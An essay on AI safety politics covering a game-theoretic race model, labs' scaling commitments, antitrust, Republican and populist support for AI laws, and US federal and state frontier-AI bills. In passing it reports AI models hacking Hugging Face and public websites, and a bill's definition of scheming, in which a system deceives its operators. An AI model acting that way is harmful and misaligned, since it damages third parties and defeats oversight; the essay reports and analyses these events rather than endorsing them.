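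Some of the companies that signed the letter could sell defensive AI, so they would clearly gain from public spending on it. Hospitals would gain too, and a government could limit the companies' windfall by buying from several suppliers and testing what it buys.

Mandatory tests are harder to judge. They would burden the leading companies first, as Amodei says, but much depends on where the threshold is set and who pays for the tests. A power to block releases would probably affect open models most. Nobody can recall an open model once it is released, so a cautious regulator would want more proof beforehand.

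Slowing development of only the best models would help challengers catch up. It could also suit the leaders, who would save money and keep their positions relative to one another. A joint slowdown might need an antitrust exemption, because competition law could otherwise forbid such an agreement between rivals. Competition authorities would then also have to ask who benefits.

The warnings can also be used as evidence against the companies. On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and three other groups asked a San Francisco court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXSI from developing or deploying new models. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports that the complaint cites the companies' own statements that their technology could someday destroy humanity, as well as cyberattacks and other harmful actions by AI systems. In a message reposted by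 Sommer (2026), Public Citizen pointed to these incidents "even leaving aside some of the CEO's most grandiose claims". The plaintiffs therefore need not trust the executives' predictions to use them in court.

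## Competition between AI companies as the danger

Public Citizen's lawsuit would stop five rivals at once. If a court stopped only one of them, the other four could carry on and take its customers, so a careful company has a reason not to stop alone. Some people in AI safety think this rivalry is a main source of danger. If companies cut safety work to keep up with each other, the world may be safer with fewer AI companies or with companies that cooperate, although antitrust law tends to discourage both.

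### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this worry as a game. Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI, and only the first to finish matters. Each team's skill at building AI, its capability *c*, is drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. Each team also chooses a safety level, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

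A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the team's payoff is 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0, the team does not mind who wins, and at *e* = 1, it considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

Suppose a team reduces its safety level by a tiny amount, ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning is worth *s* × *e* more to it than letting a rival win. But with *n* equally careful teams it already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and those wins are now riskier by ε. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss, which happens at

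*s* = µ / (*e* × *n*)

or at complete safety if that comes to more than 1. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no team can do better by changing its own safety level while the others keep theirs.

When µ = 1 and *e* = 1, dropping every precaution helps a team as much as moving from the lowest possible capability to the highest. A lone team would choose complete safety. Two teams would each choose a safety level of 1/2, which makes the chance of disaster 50%, and five would each choose 1/5, which raises it to 80%. A team with four rivals will probably lose anyway, so it has less to lose by taking risks.

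Armstrong and colleagues conclude that the best way to reduce the number of teams is to encourage them to merge. They also recommend reducing enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries or agreeing on common aims. In this example, that can lower the risk more than merging does. Five teams with *e* = 0.2 would all choose complete safety, while merging five bitter rivals into two teams would still leave a 50% chance of disaster.

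### What the teams know about each other

These figures assume that no team knows its own capability or any other team's. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the truth in 2013, when nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. They also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's.

Their formulas give these chances of disaster for the hostile race above and for a milder one, in which capability matters more (µ = 5) and enmity is lower (*e* = 0.5):

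| What teams know | Hostile race, two teams | Hostile race, five teams | Milder race, two teams | Milder race, five teams |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own | 67% | 83% | 3.0% | 1.3% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 9.7% | 21.9% |

In the model, the race is always safest when teams know no one's capability. When they know everyone's, the leader takes only as many precautions as its lead allows. Its safety level is its lead divided by *e*, the enmity between teams, so a team that is 0.3 ahead of a bitter rival (*e* = 1) chooses a safety level of 0.3. Adding teams tends to narrow the gap between the top two, so the leader takes more risks.

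More teams can reduce the danger when each knows only its own capability. Strong teams then expect to win and take precautions, while weak teams take more risks. In the milder race, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 3.0% to 1.3%, because a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than one. An antitrust lawyer could cite this result, but AI companies now publish test scores with their models, so they know much about each other's capability. OpenAI recently went further and published how well successive models predict text, partly to help create a common measure of progress, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). In the model, such openness can make a race more dangerous, but companies also need a shared measure to agree on when to slow down.

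Competition authorities have good reason to worry when a market leader buys its closest rival, but in the model that purchase could lengthen the leader's lead and so allow it to take more safety precautions. If a court instead split a leading developer into several firms with identical AI systems, the lead would be zero and the model would predict certain disaster. Nobody should take that prediction literally, because the model leaves out customers, courts and regulators. Still, equally advanced companies plausibly have the least time for testing.

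### Racing as a collective action problem

Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield argue in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) that companies can end up in a dangerous race even if they would all rather be careful. They call the race to the bottom on safety a collective action problem, in a passage quoted in Felstead's *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025). All the companies would be better off cooperating, but each believes it gains by defecting.

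Suppose two companies could each spend another three months testing a model. If only one does, the other takes its customers. If both test or both skip the tests, neither gains an advantage, but skipping them leaves both models less safe. Each company does better by skipping the tests, whatever the other does, even though both would prefer that both test. A promise that each could enforce against the other, or a law that applied to both, would solve this problem without a merger.

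Felstead lists several ways for rival developers to cooperate. They could test each other's models, report accidents to each other, share computing power for safety work, or agree to pause if a model crosses a danger threshold. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025 while continuing to compete. An agreement to pause would be harder, partly because competition law might forbid it.

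### Company commitments that depend on rivals

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, tied the development of more capable models to stronger safeguards. As PC Gamer quotes it, the policy required the company "to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures could not keep up. Anthropic dropped this commitment in the third version, which took effect on 24 February 2026.

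Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to "a collective action problem". It separates the measures Anthropic plans to take whatever its rivals do from those it recommends for the whole industry, and says of the latter that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Anthropic argued that if one developer paused and the others did not, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It acknowledged that this had not yet happened. Semafor reported that an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

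Anthropic still promises to delay development and deployment in two situations. The first is when it has, or will soon have, a model that could dramatically speed up research, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It would then wait until it could make a strong case that catastrophic risk was contained, or until it no longer believed it had a significant lead. This closely matches the race model, in which the leader takes as many precautions as its lead allows. The second is when every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures and Anthropic's are weaker. Neither promise covers a close race with a careless rival, which is the most dangerous case in the race model. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate, but this is not a commitment that outsiders can hold it to.

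Competition was only one of the reasons Anthropic (2026) gave for the change. It also blamed an anti-regulatory political climate and tests that could not settle whether a model was dangerous, and said that some of the strictest safeguards might be impossible for any company to build alone. For example, the research organisation RAND had judged that protecting a model from the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible". A company with no rivals would have had that problem too. The change is therefore good evidence that competition weakens expensive promises, but only weak evidence that a monopolist would have kept them.

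OpenAI made its safeguards partly dependent on rivals in April 2025, when *Our updated Preparedness Framework* announced that "we may adjust our requirements" if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Fortune reported criticism of this line, but the framework attaches conditions to any adjustment. OpenAI must rigorously confirm what the rival has done, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer".

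That last condition would keep two companies with the same clause from pushing each other lower step by step, because neither could go below the other. A third company without the clause could still lower the minimum for both.

The clause allows OpenAI to weaken its safeguards but does not oblige it to, and in the summer of 2026 the company strengthened them. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI explained that it had slowed its own development after its models hacked Hugging Face and tests suggested that its Astra model might have critical cyberattack abilities. It reported "great cost and delays" to its research. Its new monitoring system alone used about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored. In September, Altman discussed coordinating a voluntary pause with rival developers (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears,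 pinkie promises it's being responsible*). On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

So companies in a close race can slow down without a binding agreement, which counts against the strongest version of the race argument. But OpenAI slowed down after a serious accident, and a company can pause general release while continuing internal use. OpenAI also doubts that restraint by one company is enough. Its *People must remain in control of the future*, published on the day of Anthropic's announcement, says that competition "helps prevent a concentration of power", but proposes safety standards that all developers would share.

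Rivalry has also led companies to adopt some of each other's precautions. Anthropic hoped its first safety policy would start a "race to the top", and within a few months OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks. Some companies also copied Anthropic's filters that block help with biological weapons. Anthropic says it had the resources to adopt these safeguards on its own. Companies seem to match a rival's precautions when these take fairly few resources, and competition seems to do the most damage to more demanding ones.

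### The anti-monopoly reply

An anti-monopoly campaigner would first point out that dominant companies help fund the race, so breaking up the biggest funders might slow it down. The campaigner could also blame the reward for winning. *Beyond Monoliths* (Quirke, Oozeer and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers expect the winner to take most of the market, which gives leading companies "real incentives to under-evaluate and under-report potential risks" so that they can release models sooner. Several of the paper's authors work for Martian, which directs users' questions to different companies' models, so they have a commercial interest in a less concentrated market.

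The race model gives this reply some support. A winner-takes-all market has the same effect as high enmity, because the losers are left with nothing. Rules that made it easy for customers to switch, or stopped cloud owners from favouring their own models, would let the losers stay in business. That would lower *e*, and in the model five companies with little to lose from coming second are safer than two that must win. Someone who accepts the model should worry about a break-up that adds companies to the race, but could still support antitrust measures that reduce what the winner gains.

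In the model, a lone team chooses complete safety because it loses nothing by waiting and would lose everything in a disaster. That assumption is generous, because a real monopolist has investors who want revenue, and most victims of an accident would be people outside the company. Its customers could not punish it by switching to a competitor, and it could spend its profits on weakening regulators.

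The model also counts every AI that works as intended as a success, even if a chief executive uses it to seize power, as Davidson and colleagues fear. It therefore measures the danger of having too many developers but not of having only one.

Companies might also compete on safety if accidents were expensive enough. Brookings' *With AI, we need both competition and safety* (2024) accepts that, without common standards, some companies will cut corners and leave society with the costs. It proposes enforceable standards and market rewards for companies that exceed them. It also cites the duty of care, the common-law principle that suppliers must anticipate and reduce harm from their products. Brookings discloses that Microsoft and IBM are donors, but it still wants antitrust investigations of AI companies to continue.

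Armstrong and colleagues left liability out, but it is easy to add a penalty, *L*, that the winner pays if it causes a disaster. When teams know nobody's capability, balancing gain against loss as before gives

*s* = (*L* + µ(1 + *L*)/*n*) / (*e* + *L*)

up to a maximum of 1. If the penalty is as large as the prize (*L* = 1), five teams in the hostile race choose a safety level of 0.7 instead of 0.2. The chance of disaster falls from 80% to 30%, and with two teams it falls from 50% to zero.

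The penalty would be hard to collect, because no company could pay for a pandemic that killed millions. Liability is more useful for smaller accidents, such as the Hugging Face hack, because it can make a careless company pay before it builds something worse. This works only if courts and lawmakers are willing to act on warning signs.

### Which assumptions matter most

The disagreement depends heavily on how much speed a company gains by cutting safety work. If good safety work requires a fifth more computing power on some tasks, several competitors can probably afford it, and lawsuits or angry customers may be enough to make them do it. If safety work means holding back the best model for a year, a company will probably need either a long lead over its rivals or a rule that binds them too.

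A merger between two American companies would also leave Chinese competitors in the race, and the rivalry with them might be more hostile than the one the merger ended. The merged company would be safer only if its lead grew and its managers used that lead to take precautions. Anthropic has promised to do this in some circumstances, but the argument for fewer developers mostly relies on companies doing it without being bound to.

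People who mainly fear an accident have more reason to want few developers, while people who mainly fear a coup have more reason to want several. Both fears are reasonable, so merger policy is a poor basis for an alliance, and binding safety standards are a better one. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risk depends on how carefully developers train and test their models, and on whether they are "willing (or required)" to hold those models back. Anti-monopoly campaigners could support that requirement without wanting fewer companies, and it would protect careful companies from losing customers to careless ones.

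## Conservative populists as a base for AI safety laws

A safety requirement for every American AI company would most naturally come from Congress. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and no party has held 60 seats since early 2010, so such a law would need some Republican votes. Conservative populists look like the easiest Republicans to persuade because they already distrust large technology companies.

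Some conservative populists wanted to restrain Big Tech companies long before they worried about AI. In 2021 Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, proposed a ban on all mergers by companies worth more than $100 billion. Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump who hosts the *War Room* podcast, wanted to regulate Google and Facebook as public utilities as early as 2017. Most anti-monopoly campaigners would welcome either idea.

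### What populists hold against AI companies

Harm to children is probably the complaint with the widest appeal. Doug Fiefia, a Republican in Utah's House of Representatives, told colleagues in 2026 about a teenager named Adam who had used a chatbot to learn how to end his life. According to UPR's *Utah AI regulation bill stalled after opposition from the White House* (2026), Fiefia said the developer had rushed the chatbot out two weeks early to beat a competitor and had ignored its own safety protocols. This is the same argument about racing companies, applied to harm that one boy has already suffered.

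Populists also fear that AI will take people's jobs. At the National Conservatism Conference in September 2025, Hawley argued that AI was developing at the expense of working people, and two months later he and the Democrat Mark Warner proposed requiring large companies to report layoffs caused by AI. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, told Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, that he could picture self-driving trucks running on the interstate around the clock. His main concern about AI was the loss of jobs, including his own.

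The grievance about censorship is older. In January 2021, after the attack on the Capitol, Facebook and Twitter suspended Trump's accounts, and Simon & Schuster cancelled Hawley's book, *The Tyranny of Big Tech*. Many conservatives concluded that a few companies could decide who gets heard. A chatbot that answers questions for millions of people gives its owner a similar power, and a slanted answer is harder to notice than a suspended account. But this grievance may not help AI safety groups much, because a federal agency that can block a dangerous model could also block one whose politics it dislikes. Someone who mainly fears censorship therefore has a reason to oppose the agency.

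Religious conservatives object to replacing people with machines, even machines that work as intended. Joe Allen, who covers transhumanism for *War Room*, sees attempts to merge people with machines or to surpass people as an attack on humanity. In May 2025 the evangelical leaders Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez wrote to Trump supporting AI that cures diseases but opposing autonomous, smarter-than-human machines that nobody can control. An AI safety researcher could sign that letter, but might also welcome a superhuman system that did exactly what people wanted. A believer who thinks work and judgment belong to people would still object to such a system.

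Most of these complaints are about power that nobody voted for, and on this issue populists come closest to the left. On 15 September 2026 Bannon and Senator Bernie Sanders both spoke at the Pro-Human AI Assembly in Washington. The Future of Life Institute, an AI safety group, organised the event, according to NPR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon to share a stage* (2026). In March the institute had issued 33 principles for what it calls the pro-human movement, one of which is that humans must remain in charge of AI.

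A joint letter sent the next day was a stronger sign of conservative support than sharing a stage. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), which campaigns for AI regulation, and 19 other organisations asked Senate leaders for mandatory federal standards, independent audits, and freedom for states to go further. The Institute for Family Studies, a think tank that promotes marriage and family life, signed alongside Public Citizen, Encode and the Center for AI Safety's campaigning arm. The signatories also agreed that advanced AI poses "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks to humanity". So at least one family-policy group has endorsed the AI safety movement's central claim as well as its remedies. But it was one of the few conservative groups to sign, and most of the others were AI safety, consumer and progressive groups.

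### The Hawley–Blumenthal bill

Hawley's main proposal on catastrophic risk is the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which he introduced on 29 September 2025 with Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat. It would give the Department of Energy 90 days to set up a testing programme for AI systems trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers of these systems would have to take part and hand over code, training data and model weights on request. Anyone who refused could not release such a system, even as open source, and would pay a fine of at least $1 million a day.

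The programme would measure how likely each system is to cause an "adverse AI incident". The definition covers loss of control, use as a weapon by an enemy, threats to critical infrastructure, and "scheming behavior", in which a system deceives the people who run it. It also covers "a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition, and healthy labor markets". Hawley and Blumenthal therefore combine the worries of AI safety groups, antitrust lawyers and trade unions in one definition, which few other bills do.

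The bill is less strict than it looks, because developers must take part in the tests but do not have to pass them. A company that cooperated fully could still release a model that did badly. The department would report on the risks and recommend ways to contain them, but only a later law could make the company follow the advice. The ban also covers only release outside the company, so a developer in the programme could keep using a risky model internally.

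Hawley and Blumenthal left the harder decisions to a later Congress. The department would have 360 days to recommend a permanent oversight system, including standards, licensing requirements and ways to monitor AI hardware. It would also develop options for managing superintelligence, up to "potential nationalization". Most Republicans would find a proposal to consider nationalization hard to accept from a Democrat. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

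The computing threshold could become a problem sooner, because developers keep finding ways to get more from the same computing power. A dangerous model could eventually be trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. The Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution. That protects companies from an official who wants to regulate everything, but it leaves the programme dependent on a slow legislature.

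The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee on the day Hawley introduced it. LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* page showed no further action as of June 2026. In September 2026, after AI agents had hacked public websites, Hawley and Blumenthal asked congressional leaders for a vote, writing that "industry-led evaluations are not enough" (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). The bill will expire if it has not passed by the time this Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

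Hawley has since added a proposal on liability, arguing at a hearing he chaired on 30 September that AI agents are products and that companies should pay if they build them recklessly. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that his planned bill would make developers liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. It would also clarify that criminal penalties for hacking apply to companies or users who deploy an agent to commit crimes. Product liability suits populists well because it punishes companies without creating a new agency. But most of the other Republicans at the hearing talked about the need to compete with China.

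### Republican bills in the states

State legislatures suit this kind of politics better, since many conservatives want states to make their own rules. Utah's Republican legislature passed a law in 2024 that requires companies to disclose when people are dealing with generative AI. Texas followed in 2025 with a law against AI systems designed to encourage self-harm or crime. The Texas law depends on the developer's intent, so it would not help much with a system that escaped its developer's control.

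Fiefia's bill, HB 286, went further and would have required frontier developers to publish safety and child-protection plans, report serious incidents, and protect employees who raised concerns. It was in effect a conservative version of California's earlier SB 53, which AI safety groups had sponsored. The Washington Examiner's *Why is the White House trying to kill common-sense AI legislation* (2026) defended it to conservatives by listing what it left out, including a new agency and any right for private citizens to sue. According to News From The States, Fiefia assured a committee that the bill would not interfere with how companies develop their models.

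The White House ended the bill's chances with one sentence in a memo to Utah's Republican Senate leader, *Opposition to Utah HB 286*, dated 12 February 2026. Its Office of Intergovernmental Affairs called it "an unfixable bill that goes against the Administration's AI Agenda". The memo gave no legal argument. White House officials had also pressed Fiefia to abandon the bill, according to Axios' *White House pressures Utah lawmaker to kill AI transparency bill* (2026).

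The opposition surprised some conservatives, because Trump had seemed to promise an exemption for child safety. The law firm Mintz (2026) noted that his executive order of December 2025, which aimed to stop states from regulating AI, hinted at one. An opinion article in Deseret News (2026) described that exemption as a compromise with Trump's voters and accused the White House of breaking it. In a joint letter quoted by Mintz, Republican legislators also protested against officials who pressed states to drop bills on risks at leading AI labs. Parents RISE!, an advocacy group, used populist language against Trump's staff, blaming "unelected officials in D.C."

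The memo had no legal force, so Utah's House could still have passed the bill. Instead, the Republican majority leader, Casey Snider, moved to set it aside, and it never got a final vote. The Speaker, Mike Schultz, said he understood the administration's concerns and would keep studying the bill. He also promised to move ahead with a separate bill on companion chatbots.

This is strong evidence that conservative populists are not a reliable base for AI safety laws. HB 286 had a Republican sponsor, a story about a dead child and a legislature with experience of regulating AI, and party leaders still backed down because of a memo. It is weaker evidence about what legislators wanted, because nobody had to vote. Some of the Republicans who let the bill die may have agreed with it but seen little reason to fight their own president over a state transparency law.

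### Republican sponsors in Congress

The strongest federal proposal with Republican support came from Utah too. Utah congresswoman Celeste Maloy and two Democrats, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, released an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November 2026, and a discussion draft followed within about two weeks. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the bill would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal or external use. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would be liable for unintended harm their models did to outsiders.

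The draft also covers AI systems that build better AI systems. CAISI, a federal testing centre, could limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities and require meaningful human oversight. Hashim and colleagues point out that this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. The Commerce Secretary would get emergency powers almost immediately, but most of the bill would not take effect for 18 months, which is a long time when a company can release several generations of models in a year.

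Maloy is the draft's only Republican backer. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), she argued that companies should "show they've done their homework" before their most powerful systems go into wide use. She also liked that the bill "leaves room for Utah and other states to set safeguards of their own". She makes an ordinary conservative case here for clear rules and states' rights, and doesn't present Big Tech as an enemy.

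Other Republicans have sponsored narrower bills:

| Federal proposal | Republican sponsor | Main requirement | Progress |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act | Josh Hawley | Testing by the Department of Energy | Sponsors asked for a vote in September 2026 |
| "Kill switch" bill | Nathaniel Moran | A way for people to shut down powerful models | Too little support for a vote by mid-September |
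| FRONTIER Act, first version | Jay Obernolte | Published safety frameworks, with a three-year bar on state laws about AI development | A Democrat revised it without Obernolte's name |
| SAFE AI Act | Celeste Maloy | Government testing and binding standards | Discussion draft |

Of these four, Hawley is the only one known for campaigning against Big Tech. Moran recently argued that to win in 2028, Republicans should answer voters' worries about AI with safeguards that still let America move fast. So a campaign that looks only for populists may miss most of the Republicans willing to put their names on a bill.

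### Voters and votes

Republican voters are more worried about AI than their leaders' positions suggest. The AP-NORC Center, a polling organisation, interviewed 2,140 American adults between 24 and 28 September 2026. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% thought AI was developing too fast, and that this share was 76% among Democrats and 54% among Republicans. Only 8% of adults thought it was developing too slowly. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, with little difference between the parties.

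The 54% is a narrow majority. The poll's overall margin of error was 2.9 percentage points, and the margin for Republicans alone must be wider. The poll's questions also covered the speed of AI and broad priorities, which are easy to endorse. Someone can want AI under human control and still oppose a law that lets a federal official block a model.

Even so, the answers weaken the usual Republican argument against regulation. Speaker Mike Johnson says a moratorium on AI development would make America lose its edge over China, but slightly fewer than half of adults said competing with China should be a high priority. Ortutay and Sanders report that 67% disapproved of Trump's handling of AI. Democrats have not gained much from this: 23% trusted them more on AI, 21% trusted Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither party. A politician from either party could still win over many of these voters.

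In Congress, Republican opponents of the companies have mostly blocked bills rather than passed them. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 against a bar on state AI laws. Senators could vote that way to protect children, musicians or states' rights without agreeing on any federal rule, so the vote is very weak evidence of how many would support one. A second attempt to pass such a bar also failed. By December 2026 none of the three leading frontier AI bills would have overridden stronger state laws, a change that Hashim and colleagues call remarkable. Populist resistance probably contributed to it.

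Passing a law is harder. On the day of Hawley's hearing, Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, blocked a bill by fellow Republican Marsha Blackburn that would have let people sue over AI deepfakes. Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026) describes a bitter, long-running rift between them over AI rules. Republicans who cannot agree on deepfakes will find it harder to agree on licences for frontier models. Everett and Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026) reports that talks between the parties on an AI safety bill had also stalled by late September.

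### Trump, industry and suspicion of AI safety groups

Trump is the largest obstacle to Republican support for AI safety laws. In September 2026 he called warnings about AI a "hoax" and a "sick conspiracy", and wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, as Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reports. Two weeks later he met AI executives at the White House, where they signed a safety pledge he described as "morally binding". A Republican who wants a legally binding rule therefore has to contradict the president in public. Thom Tillis of North Carolina objected to the word "hoax", but he was retiring, and even he wanted industry to take the lead.

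But the administration now regulates more than Trump's posts suggest. In early December a White House body called the SI Force gave frontier developers until the end of the month to hire outside safety auditors. Hashim and colleagues also write that a Democratic bill requiring government approval before release would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. Trump seems to object less to control over AI companies than to a law that would bind him as well. Hawley welcomed some informal government testing in September but wanted "a little more process around it". His point is a good populist argument for legislation, because a president who can approve or block models without a statute holds the sort of unchecked power that populists dislike in companies.

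Industry influences the party partly through individuals. David Sacks, a technology investor, urged Trump to sign the order against state laws. Brad Carson, ARI's president, blamed Sacks for the pressure on Utah and accused him of "giving amnesty to Big Tech". Johnson has repeated the companies' preferred position that they can police themselves, though several of their leaders now want a slowdown and rules to go with it. Political spending also matters, although companies and donors have funded both sides.

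Many conservatives also distrust the AI safety groups. In The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), the columnist Erick Erickson argued that Anthropic shareholders fund the groups demanding rules for it, and that those groups would end up advising the regulator. He quoted Sacks, who called the companies' request for antitrust permission to slow down together a bid to "form a cartel". Erickson disclosed that Anthropic's Claude had written nearly the whole column, so it is a poor source for the funding details, but it still shows what an influential conservative was willing to publish under his own name.

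People who share this suspicion can still support some rules. Erickson's column complains that Amodei's plan for audits leaves out product liability, which would make a company pay more as its products did more harm. Hawley proposed liability less than two weeks later. His witnesses included the president of METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities and which Sacks had just accused of being too close to Anthropic. So one leading populist trusts these experts enough to take advice from them in public, even as others on the right treat them as Anthropic's agents.

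So far, conservative populists' support looks like agreement on single issues, with a few dependable sponsors. A lasting base would have to hold together when the White House objects, and Utah's legislators did not. Populists have been much better at protecting state laws than at passing federal ones, because people with different grievances can all vote against the same bill. AI safety groups can probably count on populists to oppose preemption and perhaps to support liability, but should not yet count on them for licensing or for a regulator that can stop a model's release.

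Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, which will make committee votes easier to get. They will still need Republicans to reach 60 votes in the Senate. If Trump vetoes a bill, overriding him will take 67 votes there and about 290 in the House. A few populists and a congresswoman from Utah cannot supply that many, so they may be most useful in persuading Trump that his own voters want the law.

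## Do safety laws favour the largest companies?

Any campaign for a federal AI law will face the objection, which David Sacks raised against Anthropic, that safety rules protect the leading companies from smaller rivals. Anti-monopoly groups have good reason to check this before they endorse a bill, and they can do so by reading the laws on frontier developers that California and New York have passed.

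### How a fixed cost favours size

Some compliance costs are roughly the same for every company. Staff have to write a safety plan, lawyers have to study the law, and an outside tester may charge as much to examine an unpopular model as a popular one. These costs take up a smaller share of revenue at a company with more sales.

Suppose a law costs each developer $10 million a year. That is 0.05% of revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion a year, and 20% for one that takes in $50 million. To recover the money from its customers, the smaller company would have to raise its prices by a fifth, while the larger company's customers would hardly notice the increase.

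If the law exempts companies with revenue below $500 million, the small company pays nothing and the large one still pays $10 million, so the law slightly favours the small company. The burden is heaviest just above the threshold, where a company with revenue of $510 million pays about 2% of its revenue. A growing company might resent the cost, but it probably wouldn't turn customers away to stay exempt.

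Other safety costs rise with the amount of AI a company runs. A company that runs half as much AI as OpenAI, for example, would need about half as much computing power to monitor it. A monitoring requirement would therefore burden large and small developers fairly evenly relative to their size, while reporting and audit requirements are more likely to favour large companies.

### What the state laws require

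State senator Scott Wiener introduced California's SB 1047 in February 2024. It covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations at a cost of more than $100 million. No existing model was that large, according to *SB 1047* (2024), a June analysis for legislators by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, hire auditors, and be able to shut down the models they controlled. The bill would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or similar harm.

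Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, and Wiener returned in 2025 with SB 53, which Newsom signed. SB 53 mostly requires companies to publish what they do about catastrophic risk, without telling them which measures to take.

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that she signed the amended version on 27 March 2026. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

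| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (2025) | RAISE Act as amended (2026) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Threshold | 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in training costs | 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | Same as SB 53 |
| Main duties | Safety plan, shutdown ability, audits, no release at unreasonable risk | Published safety framework, risk summaries, incident reports, whistleblower protection | Published safety framework and transparency reports, plus a statement filed with the state |
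| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of training computation, then 30% for repeat violations | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Main supporters | Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode, Economic Security California Action | Encode, Secure AI Project, Economic Security California Action, Anthropic | Encode, Tech Oversight Project, Anthropic |
| Main opponents | California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet, Chamber of Progress, the investment firm a16z | Chamber of Progress, Silicon Valley Leadership Group; California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet unless amended | Technology industry |

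All three measures exclude ordinary start-ups. Under the amended RAISE Act, companies that only use, host or build on other developers' models are not frontier developers (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). SB 1047 would also have exempted anyone who spent less than $10 million on computing power to fine-tune an existing model (train it further for a particular use).

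Well-funded challengers are a harder case, and the two California bills treat them very differently. A start-up might raise $2 billion from investors, earn almost nothing, and spend $300 million training a model. SB 1047 would have applied to it in full because of its training spending, whereas SB 53 uses a revenue threshold and so exempts it from most duties.

Besides reporting critical safety incidents, the start-up would still have to publish basic facts about the model, such as its release date, languages and intended uses, and to protect employees who raise concerns about catastrophic risk. But the civil penalty applies only to large frontier developers, according to the text of SB 53 in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). These duties seem unlikely to keep out a company that can afford to train such a model.

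Frazier (2026) reports in *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults* that start-ups say the revenue threshold does not spare them extra costs. They could be right even though most of the duties don't apply to them. A bank might ask every AI supplier for the safety documents that the largest must publish, and a start-up might have to produce them to win the contract. Frazier doesn't give figures, so it is unclear how often this happens.

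The penalties seem more likely than the paperwork to favour the largest companies. SB 1047 would have allowed penalties for a first violation of up to $10 million for a model that took $100 million of computing power to train, and up to $100 million for one that took $1 billion. SB 53 caps the penalty at $1 million per violation for either model. That is 0.2% of revenue for a company that earns $500 million, and 0.005% for one that earns $20 billion. An anti-monopoly campaigner who wants to improve SB 53 could start by asking for penalties that rise with revenue.

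### The opposite complaint about thresholds

A size threshold protects competition by exempting some companies, but some of those companies may be dangerous. Newsom (2024) raised this objection to SB 1047 in *SB 1047 Veto Message*. He wrote that the bill could give the public "a false sense of security" by covering only the largest and most expensive models, because smaller, specialised models might turn out to be just as dangerous.

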